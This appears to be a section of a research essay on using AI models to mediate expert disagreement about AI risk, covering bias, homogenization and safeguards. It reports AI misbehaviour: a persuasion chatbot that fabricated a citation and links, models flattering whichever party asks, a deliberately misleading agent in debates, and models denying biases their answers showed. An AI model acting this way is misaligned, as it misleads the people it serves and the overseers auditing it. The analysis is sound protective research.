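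These views need not come from the companies' interests. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, which suggests that the models partly repeat what people have published. Few studies, if any, seem to have measured whether a model's view of AI risk affects how it summarizes arguments or chooses cruxes. Testing this would be cheap, and organizers should do it before they use a model as a mediator.

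### A chatbot built to persuade

Some advocates have deliberately built their stance on AI risk into a chatbot. Its instructions explain why they think AI would kill everyone if people built it with anything like today's methods, and it answers the public's objections. Its developer said it makes valid, rigorous arguments and that about a third of its responses were basically perfect.

A critic on an online forum found that the bot had cited a paper for a 69% figure and a quotation, neither of which was in the paper. The links it gave were dead. He called it a "lying propaganda bot". The developer replied that the website warns about invented links and that nobody had programmed the bot to fabricate evidence. The developer also said the bot had told the critic that surveys do not show that most machine-learning experts expect doom. Another commenter answered that propaganda doesn't have to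 be false, because the word covers any communication meant mainly to influence opinion.

The developer's defense answers the charge of lying, but not the concern about one-sidedness. When the critic asked why he should trust the bot over the 95% of experts who disagreed with it, the bot said that most of them hadn't studied the core arguments. That may be true, but a mediator, unlike an advocate, should also mention that many people who agree with the bot haven't studied the strongest objections.

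The developer also shared the bot's instructions with only a few allied organizations, to prevent anyone from adapting it to argue for false claims. This is a reasonable precaution for a persuasive tool, but it stops sceptics from checking how the bot works. User ratings don't show whether the bot made people more accurate, because the people who rate a chatbot may not be typical users, and the ratings measure how far they changed their minds, not whether they were right to do so.

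### Flattery in private

Models tend to flatter the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* (2025) tested models on posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum's users had judged that the poster was in the wrong, the models disagreed 42% of the time on average.

A mediator hears from both parties, so it could flatter both. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes "moral sycophancy", in which a model takes the side of whichever party to a conflict is asking. Suppose a sceptic says in caucus that long chains of argument are worthless, and a worried expert says that demanding proof means waiting for the disaster. If the model agreed with both, each would return to the discussion believing that a neutral party was on their side. The paper also found that sycophancy differs between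 a company's app and the interface that programmers use, so organizers should test the version they plan to use.

Flattery can take subtler forms. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several, including leaving out uncomfortable objections, matching the user's level of certainty, and abandoning a sound position when the user pushes back without a new argument. It also lists false balance, in which a model hedges a correct claim to avoid seeming dismissive of people who aren't in the conversation. In a caucus, the other side is always absent, so telling the mediator to be fair to the absent expert could replace flattery with false balance.

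### Experts who game the mediator

Experts can manipulate the mediator too. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) explains that averaging a panel's estimates can reward members for misreporting theirs. Suppose five experts put the risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 25%, for a mean of 10.6%. If the most worried expert claims 90% instead, the mean jumps to 23.6%, but the median stays at 5%.

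Taking the median answer to each question can produce inconsistent results when the questions depend on each other. Three experts might give 90%, 50% and 20% for the chance that people build a dangerous system and, in the same order, 10%, 50% and 80% for the chance that it causes a catastrophe if they do. Multiplying the two medians gives 25%, but the median of the experts' own products is 16%. The paper reports a general result of this kind, that no satisfactory rule can guarantee both consistent group judgments and immunity to manipulation.

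Experts could also game the ranking of cruxes. In the invented example of the six-step procedure, the worried expert and the sceptic both gave a 50% chance that an AI system would deceive its developers for months, so the question did not narrow the expected gap. If the worried expert wanted to discuss it anyway, they could claim a 90% chance and, to keep the numbers consistent, lower the estimate they would give after a "yes" from 30% to 21%. The expected gap would then fall from 18 points to about 15.6, and the question would move up the ranking.

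An expert's status and persistence may also sway the mediator. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) kept a patient's case fixed while varying who advised the model. Models tended to resist junior clinicians but were more willing to follow senior ones, even when the senior ones were wrong. Repeated pressure also affected their decisions. A famous AI researcher might have a similar advantage over an unknown forecaster. Organizers can remove names and job titles and limit how often anyone may contest a summary. A stronger model may also help, since *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade.

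The problem could get worse if experts use AI to write their arguments, or send AI agents to argue for them. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) put one deliberately misleading agent into debates between language models. The agent lowered the group's accuracy by 10–40%, and adding more agents or more rounds did not reliably help.

### Safeguards

Publishing the mediator's instructions would expose any that favor one side, but it would not reveal biases from training. The model's written reasoning would not reliably reveal them either, because Claude models often denied biases that showed up in their answers. Complete logs are more useful because they record what the mediator told each expert in caucus. Publishing the logs would discourage experts from speaking freely, so it would be better for an independent auditor to read them and report any inconsistencies.

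Swapping labels is a better test for hidden bias. Organizers can give the model the same two arguments many times, changing which is labeled the sceptic's, which comes first and which company an example involves. Its choice of questions should not change. Betley and colleagues detected favoritism by changing only the company's name. Small biases take many runs to find. Suppose an unbiased model would choose questions that favor each side half the time. An 80% chance of detecting a model that favors one side 70% of the time takes about 47 runs, and the same chance of detecting one that favors a side 55% of the time takes about 780. Repeating the test this often is practical with a model but impossible with a human mediator, who would remember the first run.

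If a model rates arguments about loss of control more highly whatever their label, swapping the labels can't show whether that is bias or good judgment. Organizers could add invented disputes in which both sides have equally strong evidence, though people would have to agree on what counts as equally strong.

Using models from rival developers should help with favoritism toward a company, because Claude, GPT and Gemini did not have the same bias. Two models could list the cruxes separately and the experts could see both lists, but this would not help with errors that the models share.

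Letting each expert correct the summary of their own view is easy and catches mistakes. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 88 of the 1,017 people who had passed the earlier checks said that the AI had summarized their belief inaccurately, even though each summary covered only one belief. But an expert may be happy to approve a summary that makes their argument sound stronger than it was, and approving summaries doesn't prevent the mediator from choosing its questions in a biased way.

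Limits on what the mediator writes are among the best-supported safeguards. Holding models to human speed and length removed their advantage over coached debaters, and telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. A mediator could follow both rules and cite a source for every factual claim. It could still mislead by choosing which true facts to present, so the opposing expert should see the facts it used in caucus and be able to add any it left out.

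Training the experts to resist persuasion might also help. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training, and found that it made them less likely to be persuaded by AI. Neither their knowledge of AI nor their trust in it explained the effect, so it is unclear whether the exercise would work for AI researchers, who already know how language models are trained.

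People in the persuasion experiments could not tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones, so a human overseer who only follows the conversation will probably miss the mediator's errors too. Overseers should compare the summaries with the experts' original words and look up a random sample of the factual claims. Each side could appoint an overseer with the power to add questions the model left out.

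## How AI mediation could make experts think alike

A mediator that favors neither side can still do harm if every expert relies on it. Experts who read the same summaries and answer the same objections may start to make the same mistakes. Researchers call this loss of variety homogenization. It can be mistaken for success because the experts' estimates move closer together and each expert may even become more accurate, while the group's average gets worse.

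### Why independent errors matter

When a group averages its estimates, errors in opposite directions cancel out, but errors that everyone shares do not. Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance s², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of the sum of their errors is n variances of s² plus n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

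s² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

With 20 experts and r = 0, this comes to s²/20, so they count as 20 independent experts. With r = 0.3, it comes to 0.335s², so they count as about three. Inviting another 180 people would hardly help, since even an unlimited number of experts with that correlation would count as only 3.3 independent ones.

A shared mediator can raise r. Suppose 20 experts forecast what percentage of hospitals will let AI make certain decisions alone by 2030, and each has a typical error of 10 percentage points. The mediator never states a forecast, but the arguments it chooses favor one with a typical error of 8 points. Every expert moves halfway toward that forecast. The table shows three versions of this invented case, before and after mediation.

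| | Spread of the estimates | Typical expert's error | Error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' errors are independent | 10 → 5 | 10 → 6.4 | 2.2 → 4.2 |
| Experts share some errors, and the mediator doesn't have them | 8.4 → 4.2 | 10 → 6.4 | 5.8 → 4.9 |
| Experts share some errors, and the mediator has them too | 8.4 → 4.2 | 10 → 7.5 | 5.8 → 6.3 |

(All figures are standard deviations. In the last two rows, the experts' errors start with a correlation of 0.3.)

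In every row, disagreement halves and the typical expert becomes more accurate, so the experts would probably be pleased with the mediator. But the group's average gets worse when the experts start out independent, because 20 errors that used to cancel out are replaced by one that every expert absorbs from the mediator. The average improves when the mediator dilutes a mistake the experts shared. The effect on the average therefore depends largely on whether the mediator makes the same mistakes as the experts.

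A forecasting trial that Schoenegger and colleagues ran in November 2023 may have produced the harmful pattern. They had 991 people forecast six quantities, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea that December. One group used an assistant with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. Another used one with instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates, and a control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Many participants seem to have misunderstood a question about Bitcoin. Without it, the errors were as follows, in units of the control group's standard deviation:

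| Assistant | Average individual error | Average error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no forecasts | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Reasons like a superforecaster | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Biased | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The biased assistant made individuals more accurate but, with the Bitcoin question excluded, nearly doubled the error of the group's median. The researchers had not planned that exclusion, and with the question included, the biased assistant's group had the most accurate median of the three. They conclude that the effect on groups is unclear, which is reasonable given only six questions. A trial of AI mediators should still score the average of each arm's forecasts, because individual scores alone could hide a loss of accuracy in the group.

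### How alike the models are

Language models tend to make the same errors, so using several of them would restore less variety than if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, for people as well as for models. But errors matched more closely among more accurate models, even those from different companies, so a panel of models could become less varied as the models improve.

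Voting among models can then do worse than using the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the wrong models mostly agreed on the same wrong answer and outvoted it.

Language models also make similar errors when they forecast. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events from Metaculus whose outcomes were known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, three forecasters with that correlation count as about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro puts it at 1.3). Part of the correlation comes from the events themselves. If three forecasters all give a sensible 30% and the event happens, all three are 70 points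 too low. The 0.77 therefore shouldn't be compared directly with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people, which come from other research.

*Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) compares people and models more fairly by applying the same measure to both. On a scale where 0 means two respondents' mistakes are unrelated, pairs of people averaged 0.39 and pairs of models 0.86. Averaging responses raised the people's score from 0.55 to 0.61 and the models' from 0.61 to 0.65.

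Models may have learned many of their errors from people. On questions that closed before the release of ChatGPT, Spiro found that human forecasters' average error in each subject area correlated strongly with the models' (0.87). There were only five subject areas, so the correlation could be chance. But a mediator for the AI-risk dispute would have learned about the subject largely from what the experts and their allies wrote, and it could easily repeat their shared mistakes while appearing independent.

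Shared errors would also make separate panels less independent. If panels in London and Beijing used the same model to find cruxes and reached similar conclusions, the second result would add less evidence than it seemed to.

A mediator has to write and make suggestions as well as answer questions, and the evidence about writing and suggesting is more disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. They scored how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the average between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

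Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the scoring software rates two answers to the same request as similar even when their ideas differ. They found that between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so the objection doesn't explain the whole effect. Neither team collected answers from people, so nobody knows whether those would have been much more varied.

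Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. In their own test with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers used the river metaphor. The answers also included 36 other metaphors, most of which appeared only in answers that offered several. A mediator should therefore ask a model for a long list of candidate cruxes instead of the best one.

### Whether people become more alike

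Experiments on writing suggest that some of this sameness passes to users. In a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, people who received story ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers rated as more creative, but the stories were more alike. Writing assistants can also shift opinions. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had people write about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that favored one side. Both the texts and the writers' answers to a later survey leaned toward that side. If every expert on a panel drafted their reasons with the same assistant, a similar shift would move them all in the same direction.

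Experienced forecasters may be more resistant. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT came out and asked whether the community's forecasts then moved toward what models would have said. They did, but no more than could be explained by both moving toward the truth, and the forecasts did not become less spread out. This is only weakly reassuring, because the study had just a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured, and its "after" forecasts date from around February 2023, when few people could have come to rely on chatbots.

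### Simulated experts

When an expert declines to join a panel or drops out, organizers may be tempted to substitute a model. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can stand in for two real experts. Both experts had labeled the same 825 tutor remarks by teaching strategy. They disagreed on 336 of them, then talked until they reached a consensus.

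The researchers gave two copies of GPT-4o the experts' original labels for those 336 remarks and had the copies debate for up to ten rounds. The copies reached the experts' consensus 52.1% of the time. When each copy also had a persona based on one expert's doctoral thesis, this fell to 47.6%. Recovering half of the judgments is a poor result, since tossing a coin would do as well if the experts always settled on one of their two original labels. (Debates that ended without agreement, about a tenth of the total, counted as failures.)

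The copies did worse when they had the personas but not the experts' labels. They disagreed on only 110 of the 825 remarks, a third as often as the real experts, and their debates about those 110 matched the consensus 21.8% of the time. A simulated panel could therefore hide most of the disagreement that a real panel would reveal.

Changing the persona also affected the labels less than changing the model did. The researchers had four models label the remarks while playing the first expert, while playing the second, and with no persona. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, labels from the same model with different personas scored between 0.68 and 0.90, while labels from different models with the same persona scored between 0.48 and 0.64. A sceptic and a worried expert played by one model would therefore probably have a lot in common.

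Labeling tutors' remarks is very different from forecasting catastrophe, GPT-4o is now an old model, and the experts' consensus could have been wrong. Still, organizers should not count a simulated expert's estimate as if it came from the absent expert. They can use the simulation to suggest arguments, then ask someone who really holds the view whether those arguments are good.

He and colleagues' main experiment suggests a better way to use several models. Six models labeled a new set of remarks, and the researchers asked the two experts to label the cases where the models disagreed and explain their choices. Models matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time with a rulebook revised in this way, compared with 57.8% with the rulebook the experts had spent six months developing on their own. A mediator could likewise have several models analyze the same arguments about AI risk, then ask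 the experts about the points where the models differ.

### How summaries lose minority views

Variety can also disappear when a model summarizes what people said. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarizing public opinion. For two of its questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers gave the models 1,000 written opinions per question and asked the writers whether their view differed from most people's. Another model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

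People who thought they were in a minority got lower scores, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 in overall quality. Opinions that software flagged as unusual also scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower than the rest, while randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by at most 0.002. However, the scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters and may itself underrate unusual opinions.

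The two kinds of minority hardly overlapped. Many people who felt outnumbered had written fairly ordinary but hesitant opinions, such as that they were unsure and wanted more data. The researchers think summaries miss such opinions because people express them less confidently. In a summary of views on AI risk, an expert who admits to deep uncertainty might therefore get less space than one who confidently predicts doom or safety.

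The summarizer can also mention a minority's topic but omit its main point. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* gives an invented example in which 12 of 200 people discussing city transport argue for better disability access. The draft summary mentions "inclusive design" but omits their main demand, which was for vehicles that wheelchair users can board.

The paper proposes three measures to detect such losses. Software groups similar contributions, then finds the passage in the summary that is closest to each group's view. Coverage is the average closeness across all groups. Diversity is the average across minority groups only, with more weight for views that are rare, distinctive or important to participants. Erasure is the total distance between the critiques that people marked as important and the passage in the summary closest to each one.

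Suppose 16 of 20 AI experts discuss how to design safety tests, while the other four object that nobody should trust long chains of argument about AI. A draft scores 0.9 for closeness to the first group's view and 0.4 for closeness to the second's. The mediator then adds a sentence about the objection, which raises the second score to 0.85.

| Measure | First draft | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
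| Coverage, weighted by group size | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Coverage, with equal weights | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Diversity | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Erasure of the one marked critique | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Weighting groups by size makes the first draft look acceptable even though it nearly ignores four people. The paper suggests flagging any group whose closeness is below 0.7, which would catch the problem whatever weights the organizers chose.

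Nobody has tested these measures in a real deliberation. They will probably be better at catching omissions than changes in how strongly a claim is worded, because software that compares texts can miss the difference between "will" and "could". The paper therefore proposes letting participants challenge any passage that misrepresents them, with extra challenges for people in small groups, and letting a fifth of active participants force a review of the whole text. It also proposes regenerating a passage without a given person's contribution. If the passage stays the same, that person probably had no influence on it.

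### Bringing up neglected views

A model can also add variety. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, built a tool that listens to a discussion and writes comments from the point of view of people who are affected but absent. They tried it in an assembly of 19 students discussing campus sustainability. Participants and facilitators reported that it started new discussions and raised points they had not considered, though some comments were too general and some people worried about relying on AI to imagine other people's views. One small assembly can't show whether the decisions improved. A comment can be useful here just by raising a good question, so the tool doesn't need the accuracy that He and colleagues found lacking.

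For AI risk, the absent parties might include engineers who run power grids, economists who study how slowly firms adopt technology, and researchers who think the subject is misguided. A mediator could raise their likely objections early and then find real people to check those objections.

An AI mediator could also pass on an objection without naming the person who made it, which might help a junior researcher who disagrees with their employer. Rewriting the objection would make its author harder to recognize but could weaken the criticism, so the author should approve the wording first. Anonymity would not remove all the pressure to conform, since majorities pulled minorities toward their view even in anonymous Delphi rounds.

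### Ways to protect variety

The six-step procedure proposed for AI risk already includes the simplest protection, a private estimate from each expert before the mediator gets involved. The best evidence for keeping human and AI judgments separate comes from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalyzed 10 sets of decisions, such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. It compared giving people AI advice with having a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person decide the cases where the two disagreed. Keeping the judgments separate was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

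The procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, which adds to the cost. It also did about 12 points worse than advice when the AI was wrong and about 10 points better when the AI was right. If those differences held elsewhere, separate judgments would do better overall whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. The AI was right 77% of the time across the 10 datasets, but nobody knows how often it would be right about AI risk. A tiebreaking vote also makes little sense when the judgments are probabilities. A panel would still benefit from having judgments that the AI did not influence.

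First estimates also help readers interpret changes of mind. If 15 of 20 experts raise their estimates and all cite the same argument from the mediator's summary, readers should treat this as one argument to check, not as 15 independent judgments. However, experts may have consulted a chatbot before writing their first estimates, so those may not be fully independent either. Organizers should ask experts to write their estimates before consulting a chatbot and to list any models they have used on the subject.

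Adding different models can help, though less than one might hope. A weaker second forecaster who makes different mistakes may improve an average more than a strong one who repeats the first forecaster's mistakes. If the first forecaster's typical error is 10 points, averaging with an equally good forecaster whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the first's reduces it only to 9.7. Averaging instead with a forecaster whose errors are typically 12 points but uncorrelated with the first's reduces it to 7.8.

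In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) used past questions to learn how much weight to give each of 15 models. On 94 later questions, the weighted forecasts beat each individual model and the usual simple averages. That method needs a record of correct answers, which nobody has for catastrophes in 2100. Weights learned from short-run questions might not carry over to such long-run ones.

More models can also be harder to use. *More Isn't Always Better*, a 2026 study, gave people advice from several AIs on questions such as whether someone would reoffend. Advice from three AIs mostly improved their accuracy, but advice from five did not when the five split almost evenly. For a panel, merging the models' suggested cruxes into one list would be better than showing experts several competing analyses.

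Giving participants different material may add more variety than giving them different models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review, reports that AI agents copied each other less and made larger changes to their forecasts when each had its own share of the evidence. It also reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not among copies of one model. Organizers could have each expert read a different part of the literature before the first discussion, though everyone should see all the important evidence before the final estimate.

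Reports that preserve dissent show how much experts still disagree, though they do not make anyone more accurate. Suppose 17 experts put the risk at 5% and three put it at 40%. The median is 5%, so a report that gives only the median leaves out the three higher estimates. A better report would print all 20 estimates and add that the three experts doubt monitoring will work on systems more capable than today's. Those three should write that sentence themselves, because a model condensing their view could easily change "will fail" to "may fail".
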